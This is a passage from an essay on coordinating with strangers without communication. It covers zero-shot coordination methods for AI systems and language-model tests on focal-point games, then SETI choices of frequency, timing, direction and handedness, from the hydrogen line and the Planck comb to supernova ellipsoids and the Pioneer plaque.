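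Less sophisticated players might not choose the odd lever in the lever game. A level-1 player expects the partner to pull any of the ten levers at random. On that assumption, the odd lever would earn 0.09 on average and any other 0.10, so the player would avoid the odd one. A level-2 player would expect this and avoid it too. Team reasoners ask which rule would be best for the pair, so they choose the odd lever.

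Hu and colleagues wanted to train AI systems to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, a problem called zero-shot coordination. The usual training method is self-play, in which a system practises with itself. In the lever game, self-play leads both players to settle on the same 1-point lever. This works perfectly in training but fails with a partner from a separate training run, because that partner has probably settled on a different lever.

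Their alternative, other-play, reshuffles the partner's labels before each practice game, but swaps only options that are interchangeable. The system looks for the strategy that maximises

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, and J is the expected score. A strategy of pulling one particular 1-point lever now matches only one time in nine, while the 0.9-point lever is the same under every relabelling. Systems trained in this way scored 0.9 both in training and with partners they had never met. Other-play also improved scores with unfamiliar AI partners in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and preliminary tests suggested that it helped with human partners.

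### When two rules are equally good

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) showed that other-play can still leave strangers with incompatible strategies. In its simplest example, two players each choose between two identical levers in two rounds. They gain a point each time they match and lose one each time they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other chose.

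The players can only choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can guarantee another match in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching to the other lever. Either rule gives an average total of half a point. But if one player repeats and the other switches after a first-round match, they mismatch in the second round, and their average total is minus half a point. Other-play rates the two rules equally, and in the experiments separate training runs produced both. If each player is equally likely to have learned either rule, their average total is zero, the same as if they had ignored the first round.

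Goyal and Janssen had raised this problem in 1996, arguing against Haller and Crawford that rational players can't be sure of staying coordinated after a match. Repeating and alternating are equally good, so only a prior convention can settle which to do. In *Breaking the Symmetry*, Bhaskar (1997) likewise found that when many conventions are possible, players face a new coordination problem in choosing among them. Oddly, a slight conflict of interest between the players often makes one convention better than the rest.

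Treutlein and colleagues defined the problem precisely for AI training and proved that a tie-breaking rule solves it. In their method, every designer uses the same randomly generated function to score the candidate strategies and keeps the one with the highest score. But sharing that function means agreeing on an arbitrary convention in advance, which strangers can't do. Treutlein and colleagues therefore concluded that the formal problem did not capture what they cared about. They proposed that designers should be able to share general ideas but not details such as code or random seeds, though they admitted that the line between the two is vague.

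A shared preference for simplicity might break some ties, and would probably favour repeating over switching. Other ties may have no natural tiebreaker. Treutlein and colleagues give an example in which one player has an extra task later in the game. After a mismatch, the players could use this difference to decide who changes levers. But "the player with the extra task changes" and "the player without it changes" seem equally natural, so they suggest that the players should randomise.

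Much more capable systems still struggle with such ties. Hayler and colleagues asked five language models to write programs for a game in which one lever paid 1.01 points, slightly more than the others, and a different lever had a big red arrow pointing to it, so each of the two was unique in a different way. Across games of this type, only Google's Gemini 3 Pro reliably favoured the higher payoff. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six of its runs, and the other models switched between the two.

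### Sharing the description

In another of Hayler and colleagues' tests, one player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog, and the other, Bob, has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can turn on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall between them and let Bob see the animal. If they had agreed on a code, the light would be the better choice. Without one, "on means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good, and players who guess which code applies earn nothing on average. Strangers should therefore remove the wall and take a guaranteed 5 points.

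The models often used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro acknowledged no inherent reason to prefer either code, then decided that "on" would usually mean the first option, cat. GPT-5.2 called "on means dog" the natural convention, because a light suggests a warning. Telling GPT-5.2 that it was playing with an identical copy made it even more confident in the light. As Alice, it removed the wall about 75% of the time before being told this and about 5% of the time afterward, although it had no consistent code to rely on.

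Stronger models don't reliably avoid this mistake. With more time to reason, Claude Opus 5 went from never removing the wall to removing it 74% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Sol only rose from 6% to 11%. A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions worked better, and copies of GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast then scored 5 points every time. But the instruction made them too cautious in a similar ten-round game, where players could establish a code as they went along. They gave up points for the safe option in every round, and their average scores fell from 83 and 96 points to 50. Strangers would also have to arrive at such an instruction independently.

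Many of the programs that models wrote for the cat and dog game used alphabetical order to match cat and dog to the two states of the light. The code this rule produces depends on the language. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat), so a player with a German description of the same game could follow the same rule and reach the opposite code. Strangers can coordinate on an option that is the only one of its kind, but only if they both describe the options in a way that makes it unique.

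Even "do the same thing again" relies on a shared description. Goyal and Janssen show this by adapting a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. One player calls the two options "top" and "bottom". The other calls them "tottom" and "bop", where "tottom" means the top option until a certain time and the bottom option afterwards. If both players choose the top option just before that time and then decide to repeat their choice, they will choose different options, and each may accuse the other of switching. The example is contrived, and minds that developed in the same physical world may well agree on what counts as staying the same. But that agreement would come from their shared world, since the game doesn't guarantee it.

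## Choosing a frequency and a unit

Hydrogen is the most common element in the universe, and its atoms emit radio waves at 1,420 megahertz (MHz, millions of cycles per second) wherever they are. Two civilisations could both pick out this frequency without sharing a name for it, much as two strangers can find the one lever in a row that differs from the rest.

In *Searching for Interstellar Communications*, the physicists Cocconi and Morrison (1959) argued that we should listen at the frequency of the hydrogen line. They supposed that an old civilisation near another star would have long expected scientists to appear near the Sun, and would make its signal easy for beginners to find. Radio waves between about 1 and 10,000 MHz are well suited to getting through space and an atmosphere. Searching that whole range for a weak signal would be difficult, but the hydrogen line provides "a unique,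 objective standard of frequency" within it. Radio astronomers anywhere would build sensitive receivers for the line early on, and the senders would expect them to.

Schelling quoted this argument in a footnote to *The Strategy of Conflict* and compared the problem to meeting someone through the personal column of a newspaper.

The radio astronomer Frank Drake also settled on the hydrogen line in 1959, independently of Morrison, according to the SETI League. The two shared some background, since they worked in the same country and knew the same physics. Drake's equipment also favoured the line. In 1960 he listened on a single channel 100 hertz (Hz) wide, using a telescope designed to observe hydrogen (Cooper and Hanks, 2025, *The Search for SETI's Magic Frequency*). Cocconi and Morrison were less guided by habit. Cocconi first suggested gamma rays, Morrison recalled in an account reproduced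 by Fermat's Library. Morrison also recalled in the magazine Cosmic Search that neither of them knew the rudiments of radio astronomy at the start. They needed a few weeks of reading to settle on radio.

### Rivals to the hydrogen line

Astronomers call such candidates "magic frequencies", and they have proposed many more since 1959. The best known is a band called the water hole, which runs from the hydrogen line to the highest line of hydroxyl (OH), at 1,720 MHz. Hydrogen and hydroxyl together make water, and the engineer Barney Oliver hoped that species would meet there as animals do at a water hole. The band also has little background noise. Cocconi and Morrison could not have proposed it, because astronomers discovered hydroxyl's lines in space only in 1963 (*The Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, 2023). Choosing the water hole still leaves most of the guessing to do. The band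 is 300 MHz wide, so it holds about 110 million channels of the width that modern searches use, and picking the right one would take 27 bits.

Other proposals use frequencies derived from the hydrogen line. In 1966, the astronomers Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan considered whole-number multiples of its frequency, 1,420 MHz, according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026). Senders might choose a multiple to keep 1,420 MHz clear for their own astronomers.

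In *A Test for the Interstellar Contact Channel Hypothesis in SETI*, Blair, Norris and colleagues (1991) preferred to multiply the hydrogen line's frequency by π, which gives 4,462 MHz. They wanted a multiplier that isn't a whole number, so that no natural source could produce the same frequency as an overtone. They chose π because it is universal and irrational, and because the result falls in the middle of the quiet part of the radio spectrum. Dividing by π would have given too low a frequency. Their possible second choices were e (2.718…, the base of natural logarithms) and the golden ratio.

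When Blair presented this work, he said that several people had independently proposed π times the hydrogen line frequency, and that this might give us some confidence that we can guess an extraterrestrial strategy. It is better evidence that physicists can guess what other physicists would choose, and even they did not settle on one frequency. Blair and a colleague published a list of 55 magic frequencies in 1993. *Interstellar Communication Channel Search of 49 Target Stars Closer than 11.5 pc*, by Zadnik, Winterflood and colleagues, describes a 1995 search at five frequencies, including π and 2π times the hydrogen line. They detected nothing, which could mean that they guessed wrong or that nobody was transmitting.

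Two proposals can also rest on opposite reasons. Cocconi and Morrison favoured ordinary hydrogen partly because everyone would know its line. *A Search for the Tritium Hyperfine Line* (1986) argues for tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, because it is rare in space, so little natural emission would compete with a signal at its frequency. The tritium line also lies inside the water hole.

Lasers offer a way to avoid choosing a frequency. Cocconi and Morrison had set visible light aside because it seemed to require enormous power or very complicated techniques, but physicists built the first laser a year later. A receiver can look for brief, bright flashes without knowing their exact colour, so *Counting on Beauty* (2008) lists laser pulses as needing no specific frequency. The receiver still has to look in the right direction at the right time.

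### The Planck frequency comb

Wright's proposal from 2020 uses constants of nature instead of a particular atom. It starts from the Planck time,

t_P = √(ħG/c⁵) ≈ 5.39 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds,

where c is the speed of light, G is the strength of gravity and ħ ("h-bar") is the constant that relates a photon's energy to its frequency. The corresponding frequency, 1/(2πt_P), is about 3 × 10⁴² Hz. This is useless for signalling, because space would be opaque to photons with so much energy.

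Wright therefore scales it down with the fine structure constant, α, which measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. It equals e²/(ħc), where e now stands for the electron's charge, and comes to about 1/137. Because α is a pure number, it has the same value in any system of units. Multiplying by α again and again produces a series of frequencies that Wright calls a comb, with one tooth for each whole number n:

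frequency = αⁿ / (2πt_P).

Each tooth has 1/137 the frequency of the one before. The tooth at n = 13 is orange-red light with a wavelength of 610 nanometres, and the one at n = 15 is a microwave frequency of 26.16 gigahertz (GHz, billions of cycles per second). Ordinary ground-based telescopes can search for signals at both.

Wright admits that the formula contains several arbitrary choices, though it looks free of human convention. Physicists often use ħ, while astronomers tend to use the original Planck constant, h, which is 2π times larger. The electron's charge is not the smallest unit of charge, because quarks carry multiples of a third of it. The scaling factor could be 2.718… instead of α. The comb could also start from half the energy in an electron's mass instead of the Planck energy. That choice is attractive because one tooth would then equal the energy needed to remove the electron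 from a hydrogen atom.

Each change moves the teeth a long way:

| Comb | Nearest tooth below 26.16 GHz | Nearest tooth above 26.16 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| h instead of ħ | 0.045 GHz | 38.4 GHz |
| A third of the electron's charge | 0.294 GHz | 363 GHz |
| Scaling by 2.718… instead of α | 21.5 GHz | 58.4 GHz |
| Starting from the electron's mass | 1.28 GHz | 175 GHz |

The first two rows follow from Wright's formulas, and the others come from his published tables. (His table for h has different values because it spaces the teeth by a factor of 22, while his formula gives 861.) The closest of these teeth, at 21.5 GHz, is 4.7 GHz from the original. That is about 1.7 billion of the 2.7 Hz channels the Breakthrough Listen search uses, so a receiver tuned to one comb could not detect a sender on another.

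The two sides also need a common rest frame, because motion towards or away from a transmitter raises or lowers the frequency a receiver observes. Wright lists four candidates: the microwave background left over from the Big Bang, the centre of mass of the Galaxy, the average motion of nearby stars, and the centre of mass of the Solar System. The Sun moves at about 370 kilometres per second relative to the microwave background. Depending on the sender's direction, using the Solar System frame instead of the microwave background frame could shift the 26.16 GHz tooth by up to 32 MHz, or 12 million channels.

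Astronomers have not agreed on a frame either. Dixon (1985) describes a search in Ohio that corrected for the Galaxy's rotation. Blair and colleagues could not determine which frame was right, so in 1990 they tried those of the target star, the Solar System and the Earth. They thought the microwave background's frame might be much better, since it doesn't depend on the sender or the receiver, but nobody had measured it precisely enough for their narrow-band equipment.

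There are two options each for the constant, the charge and the scaling factor, and four for the frame, which makes 32 combinations. The charge doesn't matter if the scaling factor is 2.718…, so only 24 are distinct, or 4.6 bits. Two parties who each chose one at random would match about 4% of the time. They would do better if both leaned towards the same simple version. But the count covers only some of the alternatives that one astronomer thought of. Wright also mentions half-integer values of n and extra factors of 2, 3 or π, and every further choice between two equally good options adds one bit.

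After publishing, Wright learned that Sivaram and Arun (2017), in *Alternative Standard Frequencies for Interstellar Communication*, and a later version of that work had already proposed scaling frequencies down with powers of α. One of their frequencies is exactly twice that of a tooth in Wright's electron-based comb. Although the two groups had the same idea and used much the same constants, they would have missed each other by a factor of two at that frequency.

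### Which units are the natural ones?

The Planck time is itself one choice among several. In *On Absolute Units, I* (2005), the physicist Wilczek considers building units of length, time and mass from three of six constants: c, G, ħ, the electron's charge, and the masses of the electron and the proton. He allows at most one of the two masses and excludes a few combinations that don't give three independent units. That leaves 13 systems, so specifying one chosen at random takes 3.7 bits.

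Several of these could reasonably be called natural. Planck's units use c, G and ħ, each of which expresses a deep principle of physics. Replacing ħ with the electron's charge gives a "classical" system, which physicists could have proposed around the same time as Planck's or earlier. Units based on ħ and the electron's charge and mass suit chemistry, because they turn the equation that governs atoms and molecules into one containing only numbers. Wilczek particularly likes units based on ħ, c and the proton's mass, which suit the force that holds atomic nuclei together.

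Different systems can have units of very different sizes. The Planck mass is 1.3 × 10¹⁹ times the proton's mass, and the units of time differ by a similar factor. Scaling by powers of α could bring the frequency derived from either unit of time down to the radio range, but the resulting frequencies would generally differ.

Simplicity is an obvious tiebreaker, but physicists can disagree about what is simple. Wright considers the Planck comb one of the options that use the fewest symbols and constants. Wilczek finds it disconcerting that Planck's units require square roots, while units based on the electron or the proton do not. He thinks this suggests, on the face of it, that the proton-based units are more fundamental than Planck's. Wright hopes someone will find an objective measure of simplicity, but such a measure would depend on the notation in which the symbols are counted, just as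 the length of a computer program depends on the programming language.

Wright suspects that, even among humans, the preferred answer depends on a person's job. An observational astronomer may find the spectral lines of common atoms obvious, because astronomers elsewhere would see them too. A theorist may prefer fundamental constants, because anyone who can build a transmitter must understand physics.

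### Published proposals as a sample

The proposals are an informal sample of what one species finds canonical, and they vary widely. If every frequency on the 1993 list were equally popular, two people choosing from it would match 1 time in 55 (5.8 bits). The list leaves out later ideas such as Wright's comb. *Searching for Extraterrestrial Intelligence with the Square Kilometre Array* (2014) mentions other proposals near 200 GHz, based on the temperature of the microwave background and on positronium, a short-lived "atom" made of an electron and its antiparticle.

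But researchers get published for new ideas, so an astronomer who agrees with Cocconi and Morrison is less likely to write a paper about it than one who thinks of a different multiplier. A list of proposals therefore counts each idea once, however many people prefer it. If half of all astronomers would choose the hydrogen line and the rest were spread evenly over the other 54 frequencies, two astronomers picked at random would match about 25% of the time, which is only 2 bits. Even Wright, who proposed the Planck comb, saw no strong argument that it was better than earlier suggestions, and compared adding it to the list with visiting one more landmark in New York.

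In practice, astronomers' choices are less scattered. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) reports that most searches still look for narrow signals between 1 and 3 GHz. This clustering probably overstates the agreement, since searchers have usually had to use whatever telescopes were available. The SETI League's *Beyond H* lists existing equipment first among the reasons the earliest searches used the hydrogen line.

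The proposals have also followed the available instruments. Searches at low frequencies became more common after new low-frequency telescopes opened around 2013. *Millimetre/Sub-Millimetre SETI* (2026) makes a case for using a planned upgrade to a telescope that observes at much higher frequencies, and argues that civilisations have physical incentives to transmit at them. Customs also differed between countries, with most Western searchers looking for signals at a single narrow frequency and early Soviet searchers concentrating on pulses spread over a broad range.

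If our own favourites can shift this much in about sixty years, a civilisation thousands or millions of years older could have very different ones. Cocconi and Morrison offered a partial answer: a considerate sender would choose a frequency for beginners and ignore its own latest technology. But it is hard to know where beginners start. On Earth, radio astronomy began in 1933 at 20.5 MHz, far below the hydrogen line.

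### Using many frequencies at once

Wright suggests that a sender could cover several frequencies by transmitting on many teeth of a comb, a series of evenly spaced frequencies. The receiver could then look for any evenly spaced signals without knowing in advance the starting frequency or the spacing. This pattern would show that the signals were artificial.

But a signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a transmitter that splits its power equally among 24 frequencies can reach only about a fifth as far on each. If stars are evenly spread, the shorter range includes about 1/118 as many of them. Suppose each listener monitors one of the 24 frequencies, chosen at random. A sender using all 24 would reach every listener within the shorter range, but a sender using one would still reach about five times as many, because the longer range includes about 118 times as many listeners and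 about 1 in 24 of them would be monitoring that frequency.

A sender with power to spare and a short list of targets could cover many frequencies, as long as each signal remained strong enough to detect. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (2026) cites the astronomer Ben Zuckerman's argument that a nearby civilisation seeking contact would beam powerful signals continuously at a few hundred Earth-like planets.

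Receivers have improved even more, from Drake's one channel to about ten billion in some current searches. Listening over a wide band can remove the need to guess the rest frame as well as the frequency. The radio astronomer Chenoa Tremblay told Cooper and Hanks that "we don't have to play as many of those guessing games." In 1990, Blair and colleagues had to guess the frame because the bands they observed were at most 50 kHz wide. By 1995, Zadnik and colleagues could cover 20 MHz, enough to include the frequency shifts they expected from the motion of the stars and the Earth.

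Astronomers still have to guess which band to search, since no telescope covers the whole spectrum, and what kind of signal to look for. Software that searches for tones a few hertz wide will miss a transmission whose power is spread over thousands or billions of hertz, as much of our own now is. Vidal and colleagues warn that searchers may forget the alternatives if they are too confident that everyone would converge on one solution.

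Even with such receivers, a good guess can make a search more sensitive, but Wright's estimate of a severalfold improvement assumes that astronomers can examine each special frequency individually, down to the noise. The gain may be smaller for the Planck comb. Physicists know the strength of gravity so imprecisely that the 26.16 GHz tooth could be about 180 kHz higher or lower than calculated, a range of about 136,000 channels. With ideal random noise, astronomers searching a billion channels would need a threshold of about 6 times the noise level to expect only one false alarm. Searching 136,000 channels would lower that threshold to about 4.3 times the noise level, so they could detect signals only about 28% fainter. In practice the guess could help more, because astronomers have to set much higher thresholds in wide searches to deal with interference from human technology, and they can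 check a narrow band by hand.

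## Choosing a time, a direction and a coordinate system

A receiver tuned to the right frequency will still miss a signal if its telescope points at the wrong star or observes in the wrong year. Schelling's respondents could settle on noon because everyone in New York keeps the same time. Civilisations around different stars have no common calendar, but they can see some of the same stellar explosions and could use them to choose when to transmit and listen.

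### Using a supernova as a clock

Suppose that a civilisation sends a signal as soon as it sees a supernova, an exploding star bright enough to notice from across the Galaxy. Let D be the distance from the supernova to Earth, a the distance from the supernova to the sender's star, and b the distance from that star to Earth, all in light-years. The light of the explosion takes a years to reach the sender, whose signal then takes b years to reach us. We see the explosion itself after D years, so the signal arrives

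delay = a + b − D

years later. If we saw the supernova T years ago, the signals reaching us now come from stars for which a + b = D + T. Points whose distances from two fixed points add up to the same total form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. Astronomers call this one the SETI ellipsoid, and it grows every year.

For example, if we saw a supernova 20 years ago at a distance of 100 light-years, the stars to watch today are those whose distances from the supernova and from Earth add up to 120 light-years.

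| Position of the star | a | b | Delay | When to listen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At right angles to the supernova | 101.1 | 15 | 16.1 years | About 4 years ago |
| Directly opposite the supernova | 110 | 10 | 20 years | Now |
| At right angles to the supernova | 104.4 | 30 | 34.4 years | In about 14 years |

In *Searching the SETI Ellipsoid with Gaia*, Davenport, Cabrales and colleagues (2022) applied the method to the supernova of 1987, about 168,000 light-years away. They used a catalogue of 331,000 stars within 326 light-years of the Sun. On average, 734 of these cross the ellipsoid each year, so a receiver who knows which event the sender used can cut that year's list of candidate stars by a factor of about 450, or 8.8 bits.

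The method needs accurate distances to stars, which astronomers lacked until the European Gaia spacecraft measured them. An error of one light-year in the distance to a star can shift the expected arrival by up to two years. The distance to the supernova matters much less, because an error in it changes a and D by nearly the same amount. That distance is uncertain by about 3,900 light-years, but Cabrales, Davenport and colleagues (2024), in *Searching the SN 1987A SETI Ellipsoid with TESS*, found that this added only about two days to the timing uncertainty for their stars.

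They then looked at 32 stars that TESS, a NASA telescope built to find planets, had observed for about a year while the ellipsoid passed them. They found nothing unexplained. One star flared at the right time, but it flares often. Davenport and colleagues had also checked 5,658 nearby stars that crossed the ellipsoid after mid-2014 against Gaia's public alerts of sudden changes in brightness, and found no match. Both searches could only have detected a sender who visibly changed a star's brightness. Radio searches are under way too. Within weeks of a supernova in 2023, astronomers pointed the Allen Telescope Array in California at 97 stars on the supernova's ellipsoid, as *Real-Time Technosignature Strategies with SN 2023ixf* (2023) describes.

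This method works only if both sides choose the same event. *Signal Synchronization Strategies and Time Domain SETI with Gaia DR3* (Nilipour, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) used four supernovae, seen in 1054, 1572, 1604 and 1987. Davenport and colleagues also tried 278 novae, which are smaller and more common stellar outbursts. At any given time, about 36,000 of their 331,000 stars were close to at least one nova's ellipsoid, too many for a targeted search. A useful event has to be rare, but they acknowledge that we can't know what an older civilisation would find conspicuous.

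### Rings around an explosion

The astrophysicist Naoki Seto has proposed a scheme called concurrent signalling, in which the receiver doesn't need to know how far away the sender is. Suppose several civilisations lie on a straight line through the Galaxy, with an explosion off to one side. Everyone can work out which point on the line is closest to the explosion. An imaginary pulse of light travels along the line and passes this point at an agreed moment, and each civilisation sends its own signal as the pulse goes by. The signals travel together, so a receiver further along the line gets them all at once, whether they come from 50 or 5,000 light-years away.

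At any moment, the receiver has to watch only a ring on the sky around the explosion. The sender also saves power by transmitting only towards a ring instead of in every direction at once.

But the agreed moment could be when the explosion happens or when its light reaches the closest point on the line. *Hybrid Strategy for Coordinated Interstellar Signaling* (Seto, 2025) calls both choices natural. Under the first rule, signals generally reach us before we see the explosion, so the rule works only for events that both sides can predict. Seto originally suggested a future merger of two neutron stars (the dense remnants of supernovae), but astronomers don't know of a suitable pair. Old supernovae work under the second rule, although their distances are often too uncertain to give a narrow ring.

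*A Proposal for Enhancing Technosignature Search Toward the Galactic Center* (Seto, 2024) instead uses a star called S2 as the clock. S2 passes the black hole at the centre of the Galaxy every 16 years. Seto chose it from the many stars orbiting there because human astronomers had studied it most over the previous 20 years. That criterion works reasonably well only for predicting the choices of human astronomers.

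The 2025 scheme combines two references. The Galactic centre supplies the place, because astronomers know its distance to within about 0.5%. A burst in a distant galaxy supplies the time. By the time its light reaches our Galaxy, it forms an almost flat sheet, and the scheme uses the position of that sheet at the moment it crosses the Galactic centre. Let L be the distance the sheet still has to travel to reach us. A signal that arrives at an angle β from the burst has come from a more distant part of the sheet, L/cos β away, so it reaches us

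delay = L/cos β − L

years after the burst, with L in light-years.

Seto's preferred burst is GRB 221009A, a flash of gamma rays that reached Earth on 9 October 2022. It delivered about 40 times as much energy to our detectors as the runner-up on Seto's list, and astronomers expect to see one like it only about once in 10,000 years. For this burst L is about 16,200 light-years, so 21 months after the flash arrived the ring had a radius of about 0.84 degrees.

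TESS happened to be observing that part of the sky in summer 2024, which allowed the first test of the scheme. Seto (2026), in *A TESS Test of the Hybrid Ring Strategy for Technosignature Searches*, found 1,035 catalogued stars on the ring, 58 of which had good enough data. The formula gave each star a window of 3.4 days either side of a predicted date. Two stars brightened suddenly inside their windows, but each time other stars nearby in the image brightened during the same 200-second exposure. Under the scheme, signals from those stars should have arrived weeks apart, so Seto attributed the flashes to the instrument.

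The test also required the senders to be quick. The delay between a sender on the ring seeing the burst and transmitting is shorter than the delay we observe between the burst and the signal. For any signal to have reached us by the summer of 2024, its sender would have had to decide to use this burst within two years of seeing it.

In *A Dual-Burst Geometrical Prescription for Concurrent Signaling* (June 2026), Seto proposed a version that uses two distant bursts and no Galactic centre. The two sheets of light cross throughout the Galaxy, and anyone can calculate the place and time of each crossing. The receiver needs only the bursts' directions and arrival times, not distances, so the rings can be much thinner. Seto acknowledges that choosing the two bursts is still a focal-point problem.

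A list of N bursts contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs. With 100 bursts there are 4,950 pairs, and picking the right one takes 12.3 bits. If everyone agrees that GRB 221009A must be one of the two, 99 possible partners remain, and choosing among them takes 6.6 bits. Seto suggests narrowing these down by how well the ring would cover the Galaxy's stars, and lists as illustrations five pairs of bursts that are about one degree apart on the sky and at least ten years apart in time. These examples show how easily human conventions can affect the choice, since another civilisation would have no reason to divide a circle into 360 parts or to measure time by the Earth's orbit.

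The successive schemes have made the measurements easier but have not settled which events to use. A wrong guess also matters more with thinner rings, because a receiver who picks the wrong pair of events will search a tiny part of the sky where no one is signalling.

### Transits and the duty to transmit

Planets provide more frequent meeting times. When a planet passes in front of its star, observers in line with its orbit see the star dim slightly. This is called a transit, and we have found thousands of planets by detecting this dimming. *Exoplanets and SETI* (Wright, 2017) describes two ways to use transits as meeting times.

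A sender could transmit while its own planet crosses its star as seen from Earth. Astronomers studying the planet would already be watching, and the signal would travel alongside the light of the transit, so neither side would need to know the distance. The sender could instead aim for Earth's transit, when Earth lies exactly between the sender and the Sun. The sender is then directly opposite the Sun in our sky, so we know where to look each night.

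This second appointment is hard for the sender to keep. The sender sees Earth's transit only when the light arrives, and the reply takes just as long to come back. A transit lasts 13 hours at most, so to time the reply correctly the sender must know the distance to within about three light-hours. Gaia's typical error for a star 100 light-years away is hundreds of light-hours. A sender without much better measurements would have to transmit for longer.

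The Allen Telescope Array is now making the first search of this kind. *A Technosignature Survey Of The Anti-Solar Point* (Gerrard and Sheikh, 2026) reports that it had covered about 12% of the planned positions by September 2026. The software picked out 169 million possible signals, nearly all of them interference. After sorting three-quarters of the remaining plots, Gerrard and Sheikh had 25 signals that appeared only in the target direction, from 10 positions that they plan to observe again. The survey searches between 2,356 and 3,700 MHz. This band includes twice the frequency of the hydrogen line but not the line itself or π times its frequency, so the survey would miss a signal at either of those last two frequencies even if it came at the expected time and from the expected direction.

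If two civilisations only listen, neither will hear the other. *Mutual detectability* (Kerins, 2020) proposes that when each can see the other's planet in transit, the one with the better evidence of the other has the "onus to transmit". Assigning roles can help a great deal, as it did for the friends looking for each other at the Mozart Café.

Kerins measures the evidence by how much starlight the planet blocks over time, leaving out the distance, which is the same for both. For planets at a comfortable temperature, the result is simple. The other side should transmit if

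planet's radius < (star's luminosity)^(−1/7),

with the radius in units of Earth's and the luminosity in units of the Sun's. For a star with 8% of the Sun's luminosity, the limit is about 1.4 Earth radii. If their planet is smaller than that, our transit is easier for them to study than theirs is for us, and they should speak first. For a star 25 times as luminous as the Sun, the limit is about 0.6 Earth radii, so it would usually be our turn. Kerins expects such cases to be rare because bright stars are less common and die sooner.

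The rule works only if both sides measure the evidence in the same way. Kerins mentions that others might care more about the light that a planet's atmosphere could block, which is proportional to the planet's radius rather than to the radius squared. For the faint star above, this raises the limit from 1.4 Earth radii to about 2.1. Suppose their planet has 1.7 times Earth's radius, and we measure by the atmosphere while they measure by the whole planet. We would conclude that they should transmit and they would conclude that we should, so both sides would keep listening.

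### The pulsar map on the Pioneer plaque

Parties who want to say where they are also need a coordinate system. Astronomers usually give positions on the sky relative to the Earth's equator, which is no use to someone who has never heard of the Earth. NASA launched Pioneer 10 in 1972 and Pioneer 11 in 1973, and both would eventually leave the Solar System. Each carries a metal plaque, designed by Drake and Carl Sagan with artwork by Linda Salzman Sagan, that includes a map showing where the spacecraft came from.

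The map uses pulsars, spinning neutron stars that sweep a beam of radio waves past us at very regular intervals. Fourteen lines run from a point representing the Sun, each to a different pulsar. The length of a line shows the pulsar's distance, and a small mark near the end shows how far the pulsar is from the plane of the Galaxy. A fifteenth line, without a number, runs to the Galactic centre and gives the scale.

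A row of short strokes along each of the 14 lines gives the time between the pulsar's pulses. The strokes are binary digits, vertical for 1 and horizontal for 0. The unit is the time one wave of the hydrogen line takes to pass, about 0.7 billionths of a second. A drawing in the corner of the plaque introduces this unit by showing two hydrogen atoms with a single stroke between them, for the number 1.

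The pulsar in the Crab Nebula, for example, pulsed once every 0.0331 seconds when Drake and Sagan made the map. That is about 47 million units, which takes 26 binary digits to write. Its period grows by about 13 millionths of a second per year, or nearly 19,000 units, so someone who recognises the pulsar could work out roughly when the spacecraft left.

To read the map, a finder would have to guess that:

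- the two circles are hydrogen atoms, and the stroke between them means 1;
- the unit is a time, although the plaque also uses the hydrogen line's wavelength of 21 centimetres as a unit of length for the height of a human figure;
- the strokes are digits in base two, with one particular end of the row coming first;
- the numbers are the periods of pulsars, and the lines show their distances;
- the line without a number leads to the centre of the Galaxy.

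Someone who took the Crab pulsar's number for a length would get about 9,900 kilometres, which doesn't correspond to anything on the map.

The finder doesn't have to get everything right at the first attempt, because it can try different readings. Eight yes-or-no conventions would allow only 256 readings, and a finder with a catalogue of pulsars could check each one. Because the numbers are long, a wrong reading is very unlikely to fit several real pulsars by accident. A finder far from the Sun may lie outside some of the pulsars' beams, but having 14 pulsars provides spares.

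The precision of the numbers could mislead the finder. Astronomers at the time knew the period of one pulsar only as 0.388 seconds, but the plaque gives it to 30 binary digits, as if they had measured exactly 0.388000000. The true value is closer to 0.3885, a difference of almost 700,000 of the plaque's time units. People reading "0.388" can infer that the last digit is uncertain, but nothing on the plaque explains that convention.

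### How to explain which hand is the left

Someone who finds a plaque can see which side of the drawing is which, but a partner who receives only a description can't. In *The Ambidextrous Universe* (1964), the American writer Martin Gardner asked how we could explain the word "left" to distant beings in a message made only of pulses, if there were no lopsided object that both we and they could observe. He called this the Ozma problem, after Drake's first search, Project Ozma.

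"Up" and "front" are easy to explain, since up is away from the ground and front is the way a person walks. The third direction, left or right, is harder. Saying that the human heart is slightly to the left doesn't help a partner who has never seen a human. Even if we described a shape in complete detail, the partner might build its mirror image, which has all the same distances and angles. This is relabelling symmetry with two options, so any partner, however intelligent, is missing one bit of information and has only a 1 in 2 chance of guessing right.

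Gardner's rules exclude some practical solutions, such as sending a circularly polarised radio wave, which twists like a corkscrew as it travels, or referring to a pattern of stars that both sides can see. Either would show the partner a left-handed or right-handed example, and the rules allow only a description.

If the laws of physics treated left and right alike, no experiment could help either. Physicists believed that they did until 1956, when Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang pointed out that nobody had checked this for the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues published the test in 1957. They cooled radioactive cobalt-60 to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero and used a magnetic field to make its nuclei spin in the same direction. The decaying nuclei emitted more electrons from one end of the spin axis than from the other.

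In a mirror beside the apparatus, the nuclei would appear to spin the other way, but the electrons would still come out mostly at the same end. Real cobalt never behaves this way, so physicists say that the weak force violates parity, or mirror symmetry.

We can turn this into instructions for the partner. Put cobalt-60 inside a coil of wire, with a current strong enough for its magnetic field to line up the cold nuclei directly. Stand facing the end where more electrons come out. In the part of the coil nearest your head, the electrons in the wire move towards your left.

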